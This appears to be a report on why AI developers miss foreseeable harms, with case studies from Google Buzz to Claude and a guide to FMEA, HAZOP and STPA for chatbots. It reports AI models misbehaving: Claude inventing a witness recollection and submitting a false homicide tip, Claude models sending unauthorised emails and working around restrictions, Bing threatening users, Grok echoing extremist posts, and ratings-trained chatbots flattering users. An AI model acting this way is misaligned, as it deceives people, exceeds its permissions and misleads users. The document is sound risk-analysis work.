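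Google added a privacy checkbox within two days and replaced automatic following with suggestions within five, according to eWEEK. EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, from the privacy group that complained to the Federal Trade Commission, notes that other people could still follow a user automatically, so users had to keep checking for unwanted followers. Google seems not to have anticipated the harm, but this rests on the company's word. Horowitz gave his account on the day EPIC filed its complaint, when it was better for Google to appear surprised than careless.

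In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot showed a different fault that had not been listed beforehand. Image generators often draw white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 then received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company post that the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Google had prepared for too little variety but not for too much, although a model's tendency can err in either direction. Classing this fault as unlisted also relies on what the company said afterwards.

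### Tay and Grok

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, was online for less than a day in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Tay's "repeat after me" function made it particularly easy to exploit.

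Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, wrote that the company had built filters for Tay, run studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the chatbot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A developer can learn from a test with that aim whether friendly people enjoy talking to the chatbot, but learns much less about what hostile people can do with it. Lee also said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which he didn't explain. Tay therefore fits best under "tested with the wrong test", but it belongs under "harm not listed" if nobody had considered a coordinated attack.

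Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed in a similar way nine years later. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model. It said the change had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. One instruction was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, much like the instruction in GPT-4o's old prompt to match the user's vibe.

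xAI had recent experience of this kind of failure. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change to its prompt, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to review prompt changes and monitor Grok's replies around the clock. That promise is good evidence that the company knew in May how much damage a few lines of instructions could do. There is less evidence about what it tested in July. Its apology described no test of the new instructions, and users provoked the posts so quickly that a hostile tester would probably have managed it too, so "listed but not tested" is a reasonable inference.

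### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. In long conversations it threatened people, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, posted the following week, says the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that the company "didn't fully envision" people chatting with it for entertainment. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that critics similarly thought Microsoft may not have studied longer conversations deeply enough. Those accounts would put Bing under "harm not listed".

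On 23 November 2022, 11 weeks before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised the same arguing and gaslighting that made the news in February. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. The behaviour had therefore already appeared in a trial, though with a different model, and it isn't clear whether anyone who approved the launch had read the complaint.

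OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to slow down, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, says OpenAI's main worry was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged replies. The *Journal* published its report four months after the launch and relied on unnamed sources. It is still better evidence than the forum complaint that Microsoft's decision-makers heard a warning, though the complaint better shows what had gone wrong by November. Together, they make "warned of and overruled" the most likely description.

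Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that the company had done a lot of safety work before launch and that some problems can't be found in a lab. He was partly right, because testers can't imitate everyone who might use a search engine. But the fix was simple enough to have been in place at launch. Microsoft limited each session to five turns, after finding that the vast majority of people got their answer within that limit. Good ratings didn't rule out these problems either, since 71% of users' ratings of Bing's AI answers were thumbs-up.

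### GPT-2 and Replika

OpenAI had been much more cautious in 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It said it would hold back the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

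OpenAI published these fears with the announcement, so GPT-2 is the best-documented example here of a harm that a developer anticipated and acted on. The effect of the delay is much less certain. It may have given other people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have written well enough to do much damage, as critics suspected at the time.

A year later, OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence on Replika, whose popularity grew quickly during the pandemic. Steven Adler recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that after the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Gretchen Krueger's tests drew some disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide, and she was alarmed that vulnerable people trusted a model with no training in therapy. She and some colleagues thought it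 risky to let Replika use OpenAI's technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked.

Besides parting ways with Replika, OpenAI banned developers in 2021 from using its tools for "adult content". This was a response to the kind of harm that Krueger says was "foreseen", but the rule covered sexual content, and a chatbot can keep a lonely person talking for six hours without any sexual content. By late 2025 OpenAI planned to lift the ban for adult users of ChatGPT.

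The evidence for this case is mixed. The evidence of the policy change dates from the time, but Krueger's and Adler's accounts come from interviews years later, and the *Times* article doesn't quote any of the memos in which staff argued about companionship. People still disagree about how harmful companion apps are. In MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), Replika's founder cites research suggesting that the app can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but acknowledges that studies finding negative effects may be "partly right".

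### The study with MIT

Researchers were right to worry about users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT but apparently wrong about its source. OpenAI didn't study its own users' attachment until 2024. By then it had a new reason to worry, because ChatGPT's advanced voice mode sighed, paused for breath and flirted so much in a live demonstration that staff cut the sound. Anyone listing the dangers that spring would probably have put the voice near the top. But OpenAI's 981-person study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked the worst outcomes to heavy use rather than to the voice. Heavy users' conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names.

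They published the findings in March 2025, the same month Altman began receiving the strange emails. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers proposed a remedy of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm.

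The colleagues' criticism of the study was reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is only a small burden, so it didn't need strong evidence. Emotional dependence on ChatGPT had been listed as a possible harm, but the ChatGPT version called HH didn't have to pass any test for it a few weeks later.

### Claude's false police tip

In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description, and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September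 and told the police in October.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in anywhere, open an account, give out personal data, buy anything or send anything destructive. Anthropic had evidently thought about what could go wrong, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". They also didn't make clear whether a false tip counted as destructive, so this harm belongs under "not listed".

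The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of the others, Claude worked around restrictions to finish a task, a tendency Anthropic had known about for months. In February it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In April Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task.

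Anthropic was also measuring the behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, records that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At a hypothetical million outputs a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 100 cases daily. Anthropic had anticipated this behaviour and acted on it, but did not do enough to prevent it on real websites.

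Anthropic also began its search for incidents with the dangers it considered most serious. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company started with cybersecurity tests in July and only later turned to milder cases. That order was sensible, but it may help explain why a false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how common they were.

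### The cases compared

| Case | Best placement | Main evidence | Does the placement rest on hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Buzz, 2010 | Harm not listed | Google's statements a week after launch | Yes |
| Tay, 2016 | Tested with the wrong test | Microsoft's apology | Yes |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anticipated and acted on | OpenAI's announcement | No |
| Replika, 2020–21 | Anticipated and acted on, narrowly | Policy change in 2021; employees' later recollections | Partly |
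| Bing chat, 2023 | Warned of and overruled | Forum complaint in 2022; later report of OpenAI's warning | Partly |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Harm not listed | Google's explanation | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Listed but not tested | Study published before HH; later interviews | Partly |
| Grok, July 2025 | Listed but not tested | xAI's promises in May; no sign of a test in July | Partly |
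| Claude's false tip, 2026 | Harm not listed | Anthropic's later account of its instructions | Yes |
| Claude getting round restrictions, 2026 | Anticipated and acted on, but not enough | Anthropic's reports from February and April | No |

### Hindsight and missing cases

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who weren't told one. This is hindsight bias, and it affects both people who witness a failed release and people who write about it.

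Retelling can also change the details of a warning. The *Times* article reports that the Model Behavior team objected to HH, but doesn't identify the person who overruled the team. About a month later, a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) that cites the *Times* called the harm "foreseeable and preventable" and said that "a 30-year-old marketeer" with the final say had overruled OpenAI's safety team. The commentary may be right that the harm was preventable, but its account of the decision is more definite than the reporting it cites.

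Vague warnings make hindsight less reliable because they fit many outcomes. MIT Media Lab's essay on "addictive intelligence" quotes OpenAI's chief technology officer warning that AI could be "extremely addictive". That warning would have looked prophetic if people had become hooked on voice mode, image generation or almost anything else. A fairer standard is whether somebody could have written a test from the warning at the time. Krueger's findings meet that standard because they specify what to ask the model and what a bad answer looks like. So does the forum complaint about Sydney, which included the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's reported worry about unhinged replies is a borderline case because it describes the fault but not when it would appear.

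Studying only the failures that occurred also makes staff warnings look more accurate than they were. In a hypothetical example, staff at a company raise 200 worries about a product. Ten come true in public, along with ten failures that nobody expected. Anyone who investigates the 20 failures will find that staff predicted half of them, and may wonder why the managers didn't listen. But the managers had heard 200 worries, and only one in 20 came true. Some of the other 190 were groundless, and some didn't come true because an engineer fixed the problem in time. It is often impossible to tell afterwards which were which, as with GPT-2. A one-in-20 chance can still justify a test that takes an afternoon, though it would rarely justify cancelling a launch.

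For the same reason, the table can't show how often developers anticipate harm. In seven of its ten rows, the developer knew of the risk in some form, but most of the rows are famous failures, and releases that went well because someone ran the right test seldom make the news. A better estimate would need a list of possible harms written in advance and a full record of what later went wrong. Hospitals come closer to having both than AI companies do.

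### Earlier incidents and ordinary users

Several of these failures had a recorded precedent, a pattern that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on the cases being typical. Sydney had insulted a user in November before Bing threatened people in February, and a prompt change had made Grok malfunction in May before another did so in July. OpenAI had the precedents of Replika and then Bing, which prompted a new discussion among its staff about how a misaligned model might manipulate people. Before a launch, a developer can look up such incidents and turn each one into a test, without predicting anything.

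The tests also often differed from real use in an obvious way. Google tried Buzz on its own employees, and Microsoft's tests of Tay concentrated on making it pleasant to talk to. The evidence for this part of the pattern is weaker, because it relies more on what the companies said afterwards and because any test will look unrealistic once somebody has found the case it missed.

Past incidents would have helped less with the three harms that nobody had listed, but these were less strange than the goblins or "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used its web browser to do sums. None of the three needed an attacker or an unusual user. They involved ordinary situations: a Gmail user with a private contact, someone who wanted a picture of a soldier, and a web page with a form on it. Someone might have thought of these harms by asking who would use each feature and what would happen if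 it worked exactly as designed, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

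## How does structured failure-mode analysis work, and how would it be applied to a chatbot?

Engineers in older industries have set procedures for asking such questions, so that the answers depend less on who takes part. The best known is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each step of a process can fail and ranks the failures. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) recounts that military engineers used it as early as the 1940s, and Apollo engineers used it later. Carmakers also adopted it, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

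### The steps of an FMEA

The team should include people with different jobs, since a nurse who gives a drug knows things about the process that the doctor who prescribes it does not. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, break the work into seven steps:

1. Map the process by listing everything that has to happen, in order.
2. For each step, list the failure modes, meaning the ways in which it can go wrong.
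3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how often the failure is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the existing checks that might catch the failure and score its detectability from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers, and score the failures again afterwards.

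Take a bicycle tyre, whose job is to hold air. One failure mode is a slow puncture. The effect is that the rider loses control on a bend (severity 7), the cause is broken glass (occurrence 4), and the check is that the rider squeezes the tyre before setting off (detectability 3). The risk priority number is 7 × 4 × 3 = 84. If a tougher tyre halves the occurrence score to 2, the number falls to 42. (All of these scores are invented.)

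The name "detectability" is confusing because a high score means the failure will probably go undetected. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on radiotherapy checks, uses a score of 1 for a 0.01% chance that a failure goes unnoticed. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected. A team that followed their wording and then multiplied the scores as usual would move the failures that are hardest to detect towards the bottom of its list.

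### What is wrong with multiplying the scores?

The scores are ranks. Everyone can agree that a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense if it is. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give an example with two failures whose scores are in the order severity, occurrence, detectability:

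$$3 \times 8 \times 8 = 192 \quad\text{and}\quad 8 \times 3 \times 8 = 192$$

The first is a frequent nuisance and the second a rare but serious injury, yet they tie. Now suppose the team decides that both are slightly worse than it thought and adds one point of severity to each:

$$4 \times 8 \times 8 = 256 \quad\text{and}\quad 9 \times 3 \times 8 = 216$$

The nuisance now scores well above the injury. One extra point of severity added 64 in the first case and 24 in the second, only because the other two scores were larger in the first.

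The radiotherapy scales have a similar problem. Raising either the occurrence score or the detectability score from 1 to 2 doubles the risk priority number, but the first change means a failure is twice as frequent (0.02% instead of 0.01%), while the second means it is twenty times as likely to be missed (0.2% instead of 0.01%).

Shebl and colleagues also summarise older objections by Bowles. The numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of them can occur, and the second highest is 900. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may describe very different risks.

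The product of the three scores puts two failures in the right order if one is at least as bad as the other on every scale and worse on at least one. The order is arbitrary when a failure is worse on one scale and better on another, which is when a team most needs help. The team can deal with this by keeping the three scores visible and discussing every severe failure, whatever its product. It can also ignore the numbers and still have a list of failures, causes and missing checks.

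### Premortems, guide words and control loops

An FMEA directs people's attention to the steps of a process and to parts that might break. Other methods direct it elsewhere.

A premortem is mainly a way to get people to say what they already suspect. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts the usual critique session, where a leader asks what *might* go wrong, with a premortem, where the leader announces that the project has already failed and asks what *did* go wrong. According to *The premortem*, a summary of the procedure, everyone first writes down reasons alone, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. Then they share the reasons. Klein thinks that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning, and the exercise lets doubters contribute by finding weaknesses. It should also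 make the team quicker to spot early signs of trouble afterwards.

At OpenAI, a premortem might have brought the Model Behavior team's worries to the product managers before either group had A/B results to defend. It wouldn't have helped with a harm that none of the participants suspected.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is better suited to that. It dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). The team takes a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". The team must then ask what would cause each combination and what would happen next, even for one that may sound absurd, such as "reverse flow". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the method to systems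 that learn from data, and its guide words include one for timing, "early".

For a chatbot, the quantity might be agreement with the user. The table applies four guide words to it, using the example of the soup-shop owner who has budgeted for 200 customers a day on a street with 60 passers-by.

| Guide word | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| More | Praises the plan and leaves out the passers-by |
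| Less | Keeps finding fault after she has corrected the budget |
| Reverse | Tells her she is wrong when she says that only 60 people walk past |
| Late | Mentions the passers-by only after helping her accept the lease |

Most people would think of the first row without help, but the last row is less obvious, and a test that grades a single reply could not find it. Guide words also make people consider both directions of an error. The word "more" would have prompted Google's Gemini team to ask whether its pictures could show too much variety.

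The drawback is the amount of work. Ten quantities, six guide words and five kinds of conversation make 300 combinations, and most of them will be uninteresting. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of this "combinatorial explosion" and adds that the results depend heavily on the analyst and on how well the guide words suit the subject.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three, and its developers designed it for accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its sensors and software worked as designed. The software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers had set the software to start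 early to spread the processor's workload, so it treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

An STPA team looks for unsafe decisions in a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole organisation, acts on some process. It receives feedback and uses it to form a belief about the state of the process, and it chooses its next action on the basis of that belief. The analysis has four steps:

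1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops.
3. For each action, ask whether it would be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out why a controller might make that unsafe choice.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes an unsafe action in which a computer disables a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because it wrongly registers the spacecraft as being on the ground. Sometimes the cause is missing feedback. Pilots at the University of Graz often broke the pedals of a flight simulator, though not those of the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to, and stronger pedals would not have corrected that.

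### A worked example: rewarding a model for users' ratings

Suppose a developer plans to add a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did in spring 2025. In outline, users rate replies, and engineers convert the ratings into a reward, combine it with the other rewards and train the model. Staff then test the result, and managers decide whether to release it.

Anyone who fills in an FMEA for this change today knows that it led to flattery, and could easily list only that failure. The table below therefore includes other failures that a team might reasonably have feared. Only the last row matches the fault that OpenAI reported in HH. The scores are illustrative and are meant to reflect what people might have thought before the launch.

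| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect ratings | Model gives slanted political answers | An organised group votes for them | Many users get one-sided information | 7 × 2 × 6 = 84 |
| Convert ratings | Model learns to write replies that people dislike | A coding error swaps thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Useless or rude replies | 7 × 2 × 1 = 14 |
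| Combine rewards | Model helps with dangerous requests | Users give refusals a thumbs-down | Someone gets help with a serious crime | 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 |
| Combine rewards | Model stops admitting that it is unsure | Users prefer confident answers | People rely on wrong answers | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 |
| Combine rewards | Model praises bad plans and agrees with errors | Users prefer approval | People act on bad advice | 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 |

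Flattery comes second here. The team gave it a severity of 5, which seems about right for people who think of it mainly as a matter of tone. Somebody who had seen Gretchen Krueger's results with Replika might have argued for 8, which would have put flattery first by a wide margin, with a score of 336. An FMEA can't tell a team how much harm a fault does. But the team has to write down a number, and anyone who disagrees can ask where it came from.

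The most severe failure, help with dangerous requests, ranks only fourth because the developer already has tests that would probably catch it. This ranking is reasonable as long as staff keep running those tests. If someone drops them to save time, the detectability score might rise from 2 to 8 and the risk priority number from 72 to 288.

Next, the team might give user ratings less weight in training, which could lower the occurrence score for flattery from 6 to 4. It might also write a set of business plans with known flaws and count how often the model mentions them, lowering the detectability score from 7 to 3. Severity stays at 5, since bad advice that reaches a user does as much damage as before. The new number is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, but this is still a forecast. The team won't know whether 3 is a fair detectability score until the test has found some flattery.

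The table covers only one change, whereas the April update combined several. Teams analysing each change separately could all have given flattery a low occurrence score and been right about their own change. Somebody would also have needed to analyse the combined update as its own process, with a row for the cumulative effect of several small shifts.

### What does STPA add?

In STPA, the launch decision is part of the system under study. The managers are the controller, ChatGPT and its users are the process, and the feedback is ratings, A/B results and the rate at which people return. The losses to prevent might include users' savings, health and relationships.

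The questions in the third step reveal several unsafe decisions that managers could make. They could release a version that gives harmful advice, fail to withdraw one that is already doing damage, or withdraw it too late. They could also end an A/B test before slow-developing harm has had time to appear.

The fourth step is to work out why competent managers would do any of this. They receive a thumbs-up within seconds of a reply. If the soup-shop owner signs a lease because of that reply and goes bankrupt eight months later, the managers don't learn of it through the feedback loop. The rating button works, the A/B test counts correctly, and the managers draw the conclusion their figures support. As with the lander, the parts work as intended but the controller still has a false belief, in this case that a version users like is good for them.

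This finding depends less on hindsight than a table row about flattery does. An analyst could have found the gap in the feedback by drawing the feedback loop, without guessing which harm would come first. The gap would hide almost any harm that develops more slowly than the test, such as growing dependence or poor investment advice.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, points to the same gap. It concludes that the systems optimise for the user's next interaction instead of long-term well-being, and that the two diverge most in high-risk situations. Several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. This may fix the problem for them, but they still appear in the managers' figures as regular users, and the managers won't hear about the problem unless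 they look for it.

An STPA ends with requirements. For a chatbot, one might be to contact a sample of users some weeks after they asked for advice and find out what happened. The questions should be about events, such as whether the user signed the lease or made up with their sister, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often mistake flattery for fairness. The results would often arrive after the next update had come out, but they could still inform the one after that. Another requirement might be that managers must answer the expert testers' objections in writing before a launch.

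Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, go further and argue that methods which divide a system into parts "cannot" identify design flaws of this kind. The chatbot example doesn't quite support them. An FMEA team could have listed the launch decision as a step and "the A/B test favours the worse version" as a failure mode. But the team would have had to think of including the managers in its map of the system, whereas STPA requires a team to include whoever makes the decisions.

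### What did practitioners think of the two methods?

Between June and August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten minutes discussing it. Her example for FMEA was a car tyre, and her example for STPA was a new surgical technique. She asked participants to imagine applying the methods to a system they had already assessed.

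Most participants liked the structure. They easily named failure modes but doubted that they could name them all. Their main complaint about FMEA was that it offers no systematic way to think about how people and a machine learning system interact. One research scientist called it "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance". This matters a great deal for sycophancy, which depends on a user wanting to hear something. The worked example includes the interaction only because three of the causes begin with what users prefer, which none of the seven steps requires.

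Participants thought STPA did better here because it starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose. Some worried that a diagram of arrows and boxes would still oversimplify social life. They also expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. A product manager said both methods are "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, and nobody tried either method on a live product. The complaint about FMEA is still fairly convincing, because it follows from the method's design and people can see it without much experience. The interviews are much weaker evidence about which method would find more faults in practice.

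Participants also asked how either method could work for a model with no defined use. A hospital team can map how a nurse gives an antibiotic, but a chatbot's users may want a poem, a tax calculation or advice about a divorce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that engineers developed these techniques for bounded, predictable systems. It finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to the setting in which people use it. A partial answer is to analyse one change or one kind of conversation at a time, as the worked example does, and accept that the result applies only to that change or kind of conversation.

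### Recent versions for AI

Researchers have since adapted both methods, mostly to study other dangers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample FMEA entry for training on human feedback. The cause it lists is that training "rewards outputs that trick human reviewers", which could also lead to flattery, but the failure it lists is a model that only appears to share its developers' goals and later takes harmful actions. The paper's STPA example examines the release of a language model, and the loss is that a malicious user obtains instructions for making a pathogen.

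Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an AI agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. For each failure mode, their summary table gives causes, warning signs and controls, but no risk priority number. This avoids the faulty arithmetic but leaves a team to decide what to fix first. The table lists 12 failure modes, from invented facts to poisoned memory, but doesn't include flattering the user, so a developer who used it as a checklist could miss sycophancy again.

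*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to sort problems that monitoring software has already flagged. It replaces detectability with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last. Scoring how hard a problem is to find has little use once a monitor has found it. Before a release, a team has good reason to keep detectability as well, since it was the highest of the three scores for flattery in the worked example.

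Boston and colleagues also sort problems into four levels of severity. People must review the top two, while software handles most of the rest. In a trial with simulated audit documents, the system sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automatic tracking. This saved labour, but the split follows directly from the rules for assigning severity, so it doesn't show that the 10,210 were harmless. The monitors also couldn't tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

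Language models can also help write an FMEA. According to a review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), they speed up drafting and suggest failures a team may not have considered, but they score severity, occurrence and detectability inconsistently, and people need to check the results. A developer could have a model draft several hundred rows overnight for every update. Staff would then have to decide which rows deserve attention, and may find a long list of plausible failures harder to use than a short one.

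## How many real failures does structured brainstorming find in advance?

A list of possible failures is worth making if it includes the ones that later happen. Hardly anyone has checked this for AI. The best evidence comes from a few hospitals that compared their FMEA lists with the incidents staff reported. In four such comparisons, the lists covered 59% to 68% of the incidents, though the narrow range makes these figures look more reliable than they are.

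### Comparing lists with incident reports

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English hospitals, 14 people in all, list what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the lists with the incidents staff had reported with these drugs in the previous three years. The lists covered 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most common kind in the records. With only 22 incidents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

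Incident reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. This makes it hard to say whether the teams' scores were wrong. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. But if staff report only 6% of failures, a monthly failure will produce fewer than one report a year on average, so the teams may have been closer to the truth.

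*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) makes the same comparison for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Seven staff agreed on 36 failure modes, which covered 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that colleagues had reported over two years. Nine of the 13 missed incidents were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were weekly scans that nobody had taken. In another, nobody had told a patient about a change in treatment. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

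Both sets of lists were weak on things that staff fail to do. The radiotherapy team had talked mainly about wrong actions. Gilmore and Rowbottom suspect that the scoring encouraged this, because a delay or a missed conversation has no easily measured effect on the treatment. HAZOP's guide words "no" and "late" are meant to help teams find such failures, but neither study tried them. The same weakness would matter for a chatbot, because sycophancy is often an omission, as when the chatbot praises the soup-shop plan without mentioning the 60 passers-by.

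Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a similar result from Yang and other radiotherapy researchers, whose list of possible failures missed 13 of 33 incidents. The missed incidents were mostly minor in both studies, but that may not hold elsewhere.

Staff may also list a failure because they remember it happening. The antibiotic incidents all came before the teams met, and the lung radiotherapy list drew on the centre's earlier risk assessments. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairer test at a German hospital, which had already listed 23 failure modes when it launched a new reporting system in September 2022. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports. Of these, 133 were relevant to the list, and 91 of those (68%) matched a listed failure.

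However, 68 of the 91 concerned a single failure, in which someone leaves out, mislabels or wrongly outlines an organ that the radiation should spare. Excluding that failure, the list covered only 23 of 65 reports, or 35%. Even this figure may overstate the list's coverage, because the reporting screen offered staff a button for each listed failure. The other 42 reports contained 16 failure modes that the hospital's list had missed, and their risk priority numbers were about as high as those of the original 23 modes.

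Twelve of the 23 listed failures produced no reports. They may still be real risks, because some of the worst failures are rare. In the lung radiotherapy study, treating the wrong patient got the highest possible severity score but ranked only 31st out of 36 by risk priority number.

### What two teams' lists can reveal about a third, missing one

The two antibiotic teams followed the same steps for the same drugs and produced very different lists. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises an earlier comparison of the teams by Shebl and colleagues. Each team named about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the top five. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common. A hospital with only one of these teams would have spent its money on largely different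 repairs depending on which team it had.

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team lists 30 failures and another, working separately, lists 24, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 24 failures are 40% of the total, which must be 60:

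$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of failures on both. The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so about 18 more are on neither list.

For the antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The teams found 83 of them, or 56%, close to the 59% of incidents that their lists covered. The match is partly luck, because the first figure counts kinds of failure and the second counts events, so missing one common kind of failure can greatly lower the second.

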